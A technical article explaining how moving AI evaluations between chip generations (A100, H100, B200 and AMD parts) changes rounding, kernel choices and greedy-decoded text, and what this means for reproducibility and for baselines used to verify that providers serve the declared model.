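# How changes of AI chips affect the reproducibility of evaluations and the baselines used for verification

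## What does a test result assume about the chip it came from?

An evaluation of an AI model is a test with a recorded result, such as the share of mathematics problems the model solved or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Reproducibility is how closely a repeat of the test matches that result. A repeat needs the same model and questions, but it may run on a different chip because data centres replace their chips as faster ones reach the market. A new chip may add numbers in a different order, and it works at a different speed and draws a different amount of power. Chip changes also complicate verification, which is checking that an operator runs a model as declared, because the checker compares what a machine does today with values recorded on an earlier one.

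Suppose a laboratory has tested its models on NVIDIA's A100 for years and now moves to the B200, which is two generations newer. The laboratory wants to know which of its A100 scores it can still use. Its outside auditor wants to know the same about the tolerances it uses, the largest differences between two runs that still count as honest, which it also measured on A100s.

The old numbers depend on the A100's arithmetic, speed and identity. A difference in how a chip rounds or the order in which it adds can change the text a model produces. Speed matters when a test has a time limit or a check includes a timing. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in BF16, a common number format, and up to 400 watts. Lenovo Press lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion operations per second and 1,000 watts, which is about seven times the speed at two and a half times the power. Identity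 means the serial number or secret key by which a checker recognises a particular device. No B200 has the serial number of an old A100, so a check that looks for the old device fails even when the operator has done nothing wrong.

A new chip usually needs newer drivers and libraries, so the software seldom stays the same when the chip changes. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey that kept the hardware fixed and changed only the inference engine, the software that runs a finished model. One model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by up to 16.6 percentage points across five engines. A gap between an A100 score and a B200 score may therefore come from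 the software, and evaluators cannot tell without a record of the software versions.

### Chips, kernels and number formats

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Running such a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, with simpler functions of single numbers in between. The part of the chip that does the multiplying is the matrix unit, NVIDIA's name for which is the tensor core. As Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, describe it, the unit takes two small tiles of 16 by 16 numbers, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total:

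C ← C + A × B

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two large matrices. It cuts the matrices into tiles and distributes the tiles over the chip's many cores, which fixes the order in which the chip adds the products. The tiles being multiplied, A and B, are in a short number format, and the total of their products, C, is in a longer one. Chip generations also differ in how the matrix unit groups and rounds the products within one instruction.

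Chips store most of these numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent and the rest give the fraction. The exponent bits set how large and how small a number can be, and the fraction bits set how closely neighbouring numbers lie. Badash and colleagues give the layouts of four formats. The last column follows from the number of fraction bits.

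| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 1, 4, 3 | about 448 | 1.125 |

NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 lists neither FP8 nor FP4, whose four bits allow only sixteen different bit patterns. The B200 supports both formats. In Lenovo Press's table, its peak speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, from 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16 to 4,500 in FP8 and 9,000 in FP4. NVIDIA quotes the performance of its eight-chip B200 system in FP8 and FP4. An operator who buys B200s therefore has a strong reason to change the number format at the same time, in which case a comparison with the A100 would reflect changes in both the chip and the format.

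### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding replaces a number that a format cannot hold with the nearest one it can. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores to within about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to exactly 1. Because the chip rounds after each step of a long sum, the result depends on the order of the additions.

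Badash and colleagues show this with three FP16 numbers, a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. In the order (a + b) + c, the first two cancel exactly and the result is 1. In the order a + (b + c), the exact value of b + c is −65503. FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds this to −65504, and adding a gives 0.

The order of addition can also change the result for numbers of ordinary size. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078 and the halfway point is 1.0039. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum is below the halfway point and rounds back to 1. In FP32 both orders give the same bits for this example, though not for every sum. Horace He reports a larger test in Thinking Machines' 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism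 in LLM Inference*. He shuffled and summed eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, though the exact sum is zero.

None of this makes a chip random. He also ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU (the kind of chip that NVIDIA makes) and found no difference in any result. The order of the additions changes when the software uses a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, often because of a change in the batch size, the number of requests that the chip processes together. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits the sums. It might divide a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20, give each to a different core and add the five totals at the end. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so a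 user can get different answers to the same question even if the hardware stays the same.

A new chip changes the order for similar reasons. It may divide the work among a different number of cores, and its matrix units may group the products differently. NVIDIA warns that a function in its matrix library may not give identical bits for the same inputs on chips of different architectures. In older documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA promises identical bits only within one version of the software and on chips with the same architecture and number of cores. NVIDIA distinguishes run-to-run determinism, where one chip repeats its own result, from GPU-to-GPU determinism, where different chips agree. A laboratory that has repeated a test many times on its A100s and always got the same output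 has evidence only of run-to-run determinism.

### From numbers to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token that it could write next. The software turns the logits z into probabilities by the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

in which the sum runs over all tokens and T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues describe two habits among people who evaluate models: some report a single greedy run, and others sample several times at a temperature above zero and report the average.

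Greedy decoding removes chance, but rounding can still change which token the model picks. If adding numbers in a different order reverses the decision margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, the model writes a different token and chooses every later token from a different text. The margin can be very small. In BF16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the software keeps the logits in that format, the top two candidates may tie or differ by only 0.125. At a temperature of 1, that difference is a probability ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

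Sampling has a similar weakness. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it. A fixed seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, can reproduce the draw. But the borders between the shares depend on the logits, which can differ slightly on a new chip, so a draw close to a border can select a different token.

### Four levels of reproducibility

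"The same result" can mean several things, and a change of chip does not affect them equally.

| Level | What has to agree | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same bits | every stored bit of the output, logits included | compare the files, or fingerprints of the files |
| Same text | every token, whatever the logits | compare the token sequences |
| Same score within error | the score, to within a margin chosen beforehand | repeat the runs, or compare the answers item by item |
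| Same conclusion | the decision that follows from the score | apply the decision rule to both scores |

Verma presents a similar scheme as his own synthesis, with three levels: identical tokens or bytes, task results within a tolerance, and aggregate statistics within an interval. Distinguishing matching bits from matching text is useful when chips change, because a model can produce the same sentence on an A100 and a B200 from slightly different logits. A check that compares logits would then detect a difference that doesn't appear in the text.

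If two runs agree at one level in the table, they also agree at every level below it, provided the scoring method stays the same, but agreement at a lower level doesn't guarantee agreement at the levels above. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes a run of one small language model on two NVIDIA chips of the same architecture. The tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, yet no accuracy figure moved by more than one percentage point and all nine recomputed verdicts stayed the same. This is only one model and a much smaller hardware change than moving from an A100 to a B200, so it is weak evidence of how much agreement usually varies between levels.

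Which level a person needs depends on the use. Someone who replays an audit to check whether a particular logged answer came from the declared model needs the same text. If the log holds only hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely when a single bit changes, they need the same bits. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a replay on another class of hardware with the same software and settings. Hashes at each stage located every difference, but the run failed as a replay of the individual decisions because only 742 of 776 items received the same label as before.

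Comparing two models requires stable scores, but not identical answers. The scores must also come from comparable conditions. If the laboratory tested last year's model on A100s and tests this year's on B200s, the difference between the scores combines the model's progress with the effect of the chip. A small gain is then hard to interpret, but a gain of thirty points would probably still show that the model improved.

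When a test result is used to check a safety threshold, a change of chip matters only if it moves the score across the threshold. Suppose a laboratory must add safeguards once a model solves half of the tasks in a test of dangerous skills. A model that solves a tenth of them stays below the threshold on either chip. For a model close to the threshold, one task can change the conclusion, and some tests are short. AIME'24, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. The closer a model is to the threshold, the more the laboratory has to know about the chip.

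Researchers disagree about how closely a repeated result must match the original. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues for near-identical output and describes bit-for-bit identity as a standard from an older kind of computing. It compares a good model to a conscientious research assistant, who labels the same records almost, but not quite, the same way twice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly states that its measurements should fall within their confidence intervals on other GPUs, while the wording of generated examples may change. Badash and colleagues object that a tolerance offers no formal guarantee against a dishonest operator, who could hide a deliberate change within the expected differences. A researcher repeating honest work can therefore accept small deviations, but a checker who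 suspects the operator has to consider what changes those deviations could hide.

### Verification baselines

A verification baseline is the set of recorded normal values used for comparison in later checks. It can contain reference outputs, tolerances, timings, power profiles (electricity use over time) and device identities. The provider runs the computation, and the verifier checks it.

Customers of a hosted model are verifiers in this sense. They pay for a particular model but see only the answers, and Badash and colleagues point out that the provider may be tempted to cut costs by serving a smaller one. A customer who has reference answers from the genuine model can check whether the served answers differ from them. An auditor can also recompute part of the work, on the same kind of chip or a different one, with a tolerance for rounding differences. An inspector under an agreement between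 states or companies may never see the model or its outputs, and may have to rely on a list of the declared chips, how long known workloads take and how much power the building draws.

After the provider moves from A100s to B200s, the customer's reference answers may no longer match word for word. The auditor's tolerance is based on differences between A100s, which may be smaller than those between an A100 and a B200. For the inspector, nearly everything changes at once, because the new chips have different identities, finish the same work sooner and draw more power at full load. Verifiers who keep the old values may accuse an honest provider, but if they widen the limits until the B200s pass, a provider who has substituted a cheaper model may pass too.

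## What changes in the arithmetic from one chip generation to the next?

Moving a model from A100s to B200s can change the results of its matrix multiplications for two reasons. The B200's matrix units add products in larger blocks and keep more bits while adding them. The software library may also choose a different kernel for the B200. Engineers can override the choice of kernel, but they cannot change the circuits inside the matrix units.

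### How a matrix unit adds a block of products

NVIDIA publishes the formats that its matrix units accept, but few details of how the units add. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, quote NVIDIA's manual for low-level programmers: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." They worked out the missing steps by experiment, as did Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. For 16-bit inputs and a running total in FP32, the unit works as follows.

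1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shifts the bits of every smaller term to the right until all terms share that exponent.
3. It cuts off the bits that no longer fit.
4. It adds what remains.
5. It normalises the sum, which means shifting it until a single 1 stands before the binary point, and cuts off any surplus bits to store it as FP32. If the program asks for an FP16 result, the unit rounds to the nearest FP16 number instead.

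The unit shifts all the terms in a block before adding any of them, so their order within the block does not affect the result. But the result depends on how a long sum is divided into blocks, because the unit cuts off bits again at the end of each block.

Cutting off bits in step 3 differs from every rounding rule in IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Valpey and colleagues show this by adding 2 and −2⁻⁴⁰. The exact answer is just below 2, so a unit that rounded towards zero would return the next FP32 number below 2. The matrix units of Volta and of Turing, the generation between Volta and Ampere, return exactly 2 because they cut off the tiny term before adding.

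The result can even depend on which factors produced a product. On a V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two copies of 2⁻²³, which is about 0.00000012. The two small terms raised the total when 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5, but had no effect when it was computed as 1 × 2.25. The unit obtains a product's exponent by adding the exponents of its factors, which gives 0 for 1.5 × 1.5 but 1 for 1 × 2.25, because 2.25 in normal form has an exponent of 1. With the lower exponent, the unit shifts the small terms one place less and keeps one more of their bits.

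Chip generations differ mainly in how many products go into a block and how many binary places remain after step 3. Khattak and Mikaitis measured both. The figures below are for FP32 output, and each block includes the running total as one extra term.

| Inputs | Chips | Products added at once | Fractional bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | V100 | 4 | 23 |
| FP16, BF16 | A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
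| FP16, BF16 | H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |
| FP8 | L40S | 16 | 13 |
| FP8 | H100, H200 | 32 | 13 |
| FP8 | B200 | 32 | 25 |

Fractional bits are the places after the binary point once all terms share the largest exponent. If the largest term is 1, an A100 loses anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. Some authors also count the digit before the point, so they give 24, 25 and 26 bits for the three 16-bit rows.

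For 16-bit inputs, the B200 behaved exactly like the H100. A laboratory that moves from H100s to B200s and stays in BF16 therefore keeps the same arithmetic inside the matrix unit, while one that moves from A100s gets larger blocks and an extra bit. Its results will differ from the old ones, but the extra bit makes them little more accurate. When Khattak and Mikaitis simulated ordinary FP16 multiplications, the models of all the generations had nearly the same error relative to a much more precise calculation.

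The FP8 units differ far more. When a sum includes a term of 1, the H100's FP8 unit drops everything below 1/8,192, while the B200's keeps terms down to about 1/34,000,000. DeepSeek's V3 technical report addresses the 1/8,192 limit on the H800, a variant of the H100.

On the H100, the instruction an FP8 program uses determines which unit does the arithmetic. One instruction uses the FP8 unit, which keeps 13 fractional bits. An older one converts the FP8 numbers to FP16, sends them to the FP16 unit and splits the 32 products into two interleaved groups. The B200 handles the older instruction the same way, so a program that uses it gets the same arithmetic on both chips. A program that uses each chip's own FP8 unit goes from 13 fractional bits on the H100 to 25 on the B200. A log entry that reads "H100, FP8" could refer to either instruction.

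### One dot product on several chips

Badash and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand, the FP16 dot product of

[65504, 1, −65504, 1] and [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001].

The four products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001. The large ones cancel, so the exact answer is about 0.002. FP16 stores 0.001 as 0.0010004, so the exact sum of the stored numbers is 0.0020008.

The largest term, 65504, has an exponent of 15 because it lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. A unit that keeps 24 fractional bits can therefore hold nothing smaller than 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or 0.00195. Both small products are below that limit and disappear. With 25 bits the limit is 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.00098, so each small product survives as 0.00098 and loses only its lower bits. All four products fit into one block on every chip in the table, which gives these results:

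| Chips | Smallest amount the unit can hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.00391 | 0 |
| A100, L40S | 0.00195 | 0 |
| H100, B200 | 0.00098 | 0.00195 |

Badash and colleagues' *Hawkeye* instead reports 0 for the L40S and 0.0020 for the A100. This conflicts with Khattak and Mikaitis, who found the same 16-bit arithmetic in both chips. It also conflicts with later sections of *Hawkeye*, where Ada, the L40S's generation, follows the structure of Ampere, the A100's generation. The smallest term that survives next to 1 on an Ampere chip is given there as 2⁻²⁴, so an A100 should return 0. For Hopper, the H100's generation, *Hawkeye* reports one more bit, which gives 0.00195 and rounds to the printed 0.0020. The non-zero result therefore probably came from an H100 and was mislabeled. Ordinary left-to-right FP32 addition would not explain it, since that gives 0.0010.

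A separate experiment supports this reading. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran nine matrix multiplications with fixed kernels in TF32, a 19-bit format that NVIDIA introduced with Ampere. The A100 and L40S gave bit-identical results on all nine, and the H100's results differed from theirs on all nine.

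### How researchers recover undocumented arithmetic

These groups all test the chip with inputs for which different designs would give different answers. To measure the width of the adder, Badash and colleagues add 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ, so that the first two cancel, and raise c until the result falls to zero. On Ampere, the smallest term that still gave a nonzero result was 2⁻²⁴.

A similar test shows how the chip rounds. With a third term of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, halfway between two values the adder can hold, the Ampere chip returned 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to the even one, would have given 2⁻²³, so the unit must have cut off the extra bit.

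Finding the blocks takes more runs. Badash and colleagues test every possible subset of the 16 products and the running total. They fill the subset with large numbers that add up to zero and set everything outside it to a tiny number, then repeat the run with zeros in the subset. If the unit finishes adding the subset before any other term joins, the large numbers cancel before they can affect the tiny ones, and both runs give the same bits. If a tiny number joins while the large ones are still present, the unit shifts it out of range and the results differ. On Ampere, the only group of more than one term that gave matching results was the running total with the first eight products. The chip therefore adds those nine terms, then adds the other eight products to the result. Hopper adds all 16 products and the running total in a single sum.

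Valpey and colleagues describe two possible designs as formulas and use a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find inputs on which the designs disagree. They then run those inputs on the chip to see which design matches. For Volta and Turing, the solver took just over a minute to find inputs showing that the adder has three spare bits at the top for carries. Ampere should need a fourth, but two solvers found no inputs that would show it in six hours of searching.

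A test of this kind can only detect behaviour that somebody thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore turned their findings into a software model of each chip and compared it with the hardware on random inputs. The models built from targeted tests alone gave the wrong bits on 22.5% of FP16 inputs for the V100, 15.5% for the A100 and 13% for the H100. By investigating these mismatches, they found the unnormalised products described above. After further corrections, the models matched the hardware bit for bit on 10 million random inputs for each range of values and on 100 million in an extended BF16 test.

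Even so, 16 pairs of FP8 numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations, and random testing finds a rare behaviour only if it samples the right region. For example, with extremely small BF16 numbers, the A100 stops lowering the shared exponent at −132 and the H100 at −133. Khattak and Mikaitis learned from a user that their software did not match the chips in this case. In one range of very small inputs, a model without this rule failed only 0.006% of A100 tests, and in a neighbouring range it failed none.

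A quirk that affects one block addition in a billion would probably escape 100 million random tests. It would still occur about four times when an H100 or B200 multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which takes about 4.3 billion block additions. Khattak and Mikaitis respond that the design is simple and leaves few corner cases, because the unit discards all bits beyond a fixed place. As further evidence for Ampere, Ada and Hopper, Badash and colleagues imitated the matrix unit on an ordinary processor and report exact matches on multiplications of that size. They did not test the B200.

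### AMD, Google and Amazon chips

AMD changed its arithmetic more drastically between generations than NVIDIA did. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) tested three generations, CDNA 1, 2 and 3, and checked their models of the arithmetic against the hardware on 10 million sets of random inputs. They had no access to CDNA 4.

| Generation | Chips tested | How the unit adds FP16 products |
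|---|---|---|
| CDNA 1 | MI100 | adds four products and the total exactly, then rounds once |
| CDNA 2 | MI210, MI250 | adds two pairs, then the pair sums, then the total, and rounds to the nearest FP32 number each time |
| CDNA 3 | MI300A, MI300X | adds eight products with 24 fractional bits, then the total, and rounds at the end |

By these rules, the dot product above is 0.0020008 on an MI100, which is exact for the stored inputs. On an MI250 it is 0, because each 0.001 is too small to change the 65504 it is paired with. An MI300X also gives 0, for the same reason as an A100. An operator who replaced MI100s with either newer chip would therefore get an incorrect result for this dot product instead of a correct one.

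CDNA 3 also treats positive and negative numbers differently. When it shifts the running total to match the products, it rounds towards minus infinity. In one test, Khattak and colleagues added a number slightly above 2⁻²⁴ to 1 and got 1. With both signs reversed, they got −1.00000012. On such a chip, reversing the sign of every input can change the magnitude of the output as well as its sign.

FP16 can store numbers below its smallest normal value, about 0.00006, as subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant bits. The MI100 uses subnormal numbers, the MI210 and MI250 treat them as zero, and CDNA 3 uses them again. A model with many values in that range would lose them only on the MI210 and MI250.

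Much less information is public about the arithmetic in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google says the TPU's matrix unit multiplies BF16 inputs and accumulates the results in FP32. Amazon lists the number formats Trainium accepts. It also advertises stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the digits it discards. If a program turns this on, reproducing a result also requires the same random numbers.

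The phrase "accumulating in FP32" doesn't specify how many products a chip adds at a time or how it rounds the sum. NVIDIA used nearly the same words for the V100, which adds four products at a time and cuts off the bits that don't fit. None of the groups above tested a TPU or a Trainium, so there is no equivalent of the generation table for a move between those chips and NVIDIA's, and a laboratory has to measure the difference itself.

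### What the standards fix

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for data-centre hardware, has standardised FP8 and several shorter formats. Its standard defines which number each bit pattern represents but, as Khattak and Mikaitis point out, not how a chip must add those numbers, so two compliant chips can return different sums from the same inputs. IEEE 754 fixes the result of each single addition, but the 16-bit and FP8 matrix units don't follow it. They would need extra circuitry to normalise and round after every step, which is hard to justify for neural networks that tolerate rounding errors. The matrix units of the A100, H100 and B200 do comply with IEEE 754 in FP64, the 64-bit format of scientific computing.

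A format's name can be ambiguous. Khattak and colleagues list two versions of the E4M3 layout of FP8 for AMD's chips. One can represent numbers up to 240, and the other, defined by the Open Compute Project (OCP), can represent numbers up to 448.

Each generation also changes which number formats the matrix units support. The V100's matrix units take only FP16. Turing added the integer formats INT8 and INT4, and the A100 added BF16, TF32 and FP64. The L40S and H100 added FP8, and the B200 added FP6 and FP4. An evaluation in BF16 can therefore use the matrix units directly on A100s but not on V100s.

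Software may use TF32 for multiplications that a program labels FP32. TF32 has the same exponent range as FP32 but only 10 fraction bits. Cooper and colleagues turned TF32 off in PyTorch and then ran kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. The setting didn't affect those kernels, which still used TF32 on all three chips. In the worst case, the error was more than a hundred times that of true FP32. A log that recorded only "FP32" and the PyTorch setting would have been wrong about the format these kernels used.

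A new chip generation can also drop matrix-unit support for an instruction. Valpey and colleagues describe an instruction that used the matrix units on Volta but runs on Ampere as a series of ordinary multiplications and additions outside those units, with different rounding. An old program that uses it still runs without an error message but may return different numbers.

### Why the software picks a different kernel

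To run fast, a kernel has to suit the chip's local memory and number of cores. Its settings include the tile size and the split factor, which is the number of parts it divides each long sum into.

Libraries often choose such settings by autotuning, which means timing many candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for nine matrix shapes, most of them taken from language models, with 72 candidates for small batches. The search selected the same configuration on all three chips for only three of the nine shapes. When they repeated the search on the A100, timing noise changed the winner for one shape, so two laboratories with the same chip could end up with different kernels.

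Even with different configurations, the outputs agreed in every bit on seven of the nine shapes, since most of the settings affect only speed. But Cooper and colleagues had restricted the search to FP32 arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. When they let the tuner use TF32 as well, it chose TF32 in 26 of 27 cases, and the H100's TF32 outputs never matched those of the other two chips. Outputs from a library that simply looks for the fastest kernel should therefore match less often than seven times in nine.

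The number of cores alone can change the result. One common rule sets the split factor to keep all cores busy. For the same multiplication, it gave 2 on the A100 (108 cores in the version tested), 8 on the L40S (142 cores) and 16 on the H100 (114 cores in the version tested). With this rule, outputs differed for four of six shapes that models use when they generate text.

Cooper and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's own library on seven matrix multiplications in true FP32. These run on ordinary cores rather than the matrix units. Each single operation on those cores gives the same bits on every chip, so any difference in the results must come from the kernel. No multiplication gave identical bits on all three chips. The A100 and L40S, whose matrix units agree on 16-bit inputs, differed on all seven, while the A100 and H100 differed on four. Similar matrix units therefore don't predict that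 the library will use the same kernel on both chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

Moving from the H100 to the B200 may also change results, even though their matrix units treat BF16 alike. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200 does not support the instruction that H100 kernels use to access the FP8 unit. That instruction belongs to a family specific to Hopper, and the B200 has its own replacement. A library needs new kernels wherever it relied on the old instructions, and the new kernels may add the blocks in a different order. Cooper and colleagues did not test the B200, so their figures do not show how often this happens.

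## How does a rounding difference become a different answer?

A new chip changes nearly every logit slightly, but under greedy decoding it changes the text only where the top two tokens had nearly equal logits. The outcome at a given position depends on the decision margin (the gap between those two logits) and the cross-chip shift (how much the new chip changes them).

### Margin and shift

Let g be the decision margin, the best token's score minus the second-best token's score on the old chip. The cross-chip shift, Δ, is g minus the gap between the same two tokens on the new chip. The chosen token changes if Δ is larger than g. Suppose g is 0.05 on an A100. If Δ is 0.063 on a B200, the second token scores higher by 0.013 and replaces the first. If Δ is −0.063, the first token's lead grows to 0.113 and the text stays the same.

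These gaps are measured in nats. At a temperature of 1, a gap of g nats makes the best token e^g times as probable as the second-best. The best token is therefore 1.05 times as probable when the gap is 0.05 nats, and 55 times as probable when it is 4 nats.

A third token can also overtake the first two. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the choice changes exactly when another token's logit gains on the leader's by more than the initial gap between them. Raising every logit equally therefore has no effect, and the choice cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin between the top two.

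Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one such fork from two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. "Know" led by 0.125 nats in the first run, so a shift of about one BF16 rounding step was enough to remove its lead.

After the flip, one text continues from "know" and the other from "have", so even chips with identical arithmetic could produce different continuations. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on a single chip, using the small model TinyLlama. Of the 59 prompts whose texts differed, 24 produced texts of different lengths. The largest difference was 236 tokens, with texts limited to 256 tokens.

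The margin between the top two logits predicts where flips occur better than the size of the rounding error does. Every layer of a language model adds some rounding error. In TinyLlama, the error that had built up after 22 layers was about as large in prompts whose texts stayed the same as in prompts whose texts diverged, but the margins differed. In 30 of the 59 diverging prompts, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the position that Du and colleagues measured, while the median margin in the other group was several nats.

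In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) found the same pattern without changing the number format. They ran another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on one GPU and compared ordinary decoding with three other ways of organising the same calculation, such as processing four prompts together. Repeating the ordinary run changed none of 60 outputs, but each of the other methods changed between 60% and 69% of 150 outputs within 128 tokens. At the 296 positions where outputs first differed, the median margin was 0.125 nats and the largest was 0.375 nats, compared with a median of 3.12 nats over all positions.

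### The probability of a flip

Cooper and colleagues measured margins and shifts on the A100, L40S and H100. They stored the probabilities of the top five tokens at each position, from which the logit gaps can be calculated. They measured shifts only up to the first token that differed, because later tokens were predicted from different preceding text.

Most choices were far from a tie. Across 2.6 million positions, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001 nats. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063 nats, which is larger than the margin at many of these near-ties.

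Their model of divergence uses two formulas. The probability that one token flips is

p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)]

and the share of answers that diverge within L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

P(g < |Δ|) is the probability that the margin is smaller than the shift, and E averages it over the measured shifts. The factor ½ appears because only a shift that narrows the margin can cause a flip. The text stays the same only if none of its L tokens flips, which has probability (1 − p)^L.

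The following estimates of p use rounded measurements. With ρ = 0.1 and the median BF16 shift in place of the average over all shifts, p is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.003. When the software stored the model in BF16 but calculated in FP32, the median shift between the A100 and the L40S was only 0.000018 nats, which gives a p of about 0.0000009.

| Tokens in the answer | Diverging answers, BF16 | Diverging answers, FP32 calculation |
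|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 0.009% |
| 300 | 61% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

FP32's extra precision makes flips about 3,500 times rarer but does not eliminate them. Near-ties occur at every scale, so a shift one tenth as large flips about one tenth as many tokens. A benchmark with 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each contains a million token positions, and at the FP32 rate about one would flip.

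One such flip occurred even after Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the model's main multiplications. The H100 still used a different kernel for attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens. In the first layer, its output differed from the other chips' output by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through the later layers until, at one position in a mathematics answer, the H100 gave two tokens exactly the same score, while the A100 and L40S favored one of them by 0.0000038 nats. The software broke the tie by choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, which was not the one the other chips favored. This was the only flip in 381,426 positions, and the final answer stayed the same.

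### How well the model fits

The first formula assumes that the margin and the shift are independent, so shifts are no larger or smaller at near-ties than at other positions. The second treats every token as a separate draw with the same p. Cooper and colleagues compared the predictions with 18 measured divergence rates, which ranged from 0.08% to 100%. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5, so the model is useful for estimating the order of magnitude but tends to predict too many diverging answers.

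One possible reason is that near-ties are unevenly distributed across answers. Suppose half of all 1,000-token answers have a p of 0.006 and the other half have no near-ties. The average p is still 0.003, but only about half of the answers diverge instead of 96%.

Near-ties are more common in some tasks than in others. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, 5.6% of positions in school mathematics answers had a margin of 0.25 nats or less, compared with 10 to 11% in answers to two sets of science questions. When the software checked several guessed tokens at once, 41% of the mathematics answers changed, compared with 81% and 74% of the answers in the two science sets. An estimate of p from one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

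Shifts at neighbouring positions are also related, because the software caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them. Khan and Kumar R tested the effect of the cache separately from that of the current calculation. Across 5,253 positions, changing only the current calculation flipped 40 tokens, and changing only the calculation that filled the cache flipped 42. A rounding difference can therefore affect later tokens even if the text has been identical so far.

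The assumption of a constant risk per token was fairly accurate in the same experiment. By token 64, 32% of the outputs had diverged. With a constant risk, 54% would have diverged by token 128, and the measured share was 60%.

A laboratory could estimate how much new chips would affect its results before they arrive, since the margins come from runs on the old ones. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate the effect of rounding. For a change of chip, the laboratory would also need the typical shift between the two chips, which it has to measure or take from a similar pair.

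### Measured divergence across three chips

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, the same software versions and a batch size of 32. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24, which test mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. They repeated each run with three seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so differences between seeds on one chip come from how the software happened to group the requests.

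| Model | Benchmark | Problems with different text across chips | Pairs of runs with different text across seeds | Mean position of first difference across chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 17.3% | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 79.6% | 13.6% | 106 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AIME24 | 86.7% | 17.8% | 153 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPQA-Diamond | 30.8% | 12.1% | 114 |
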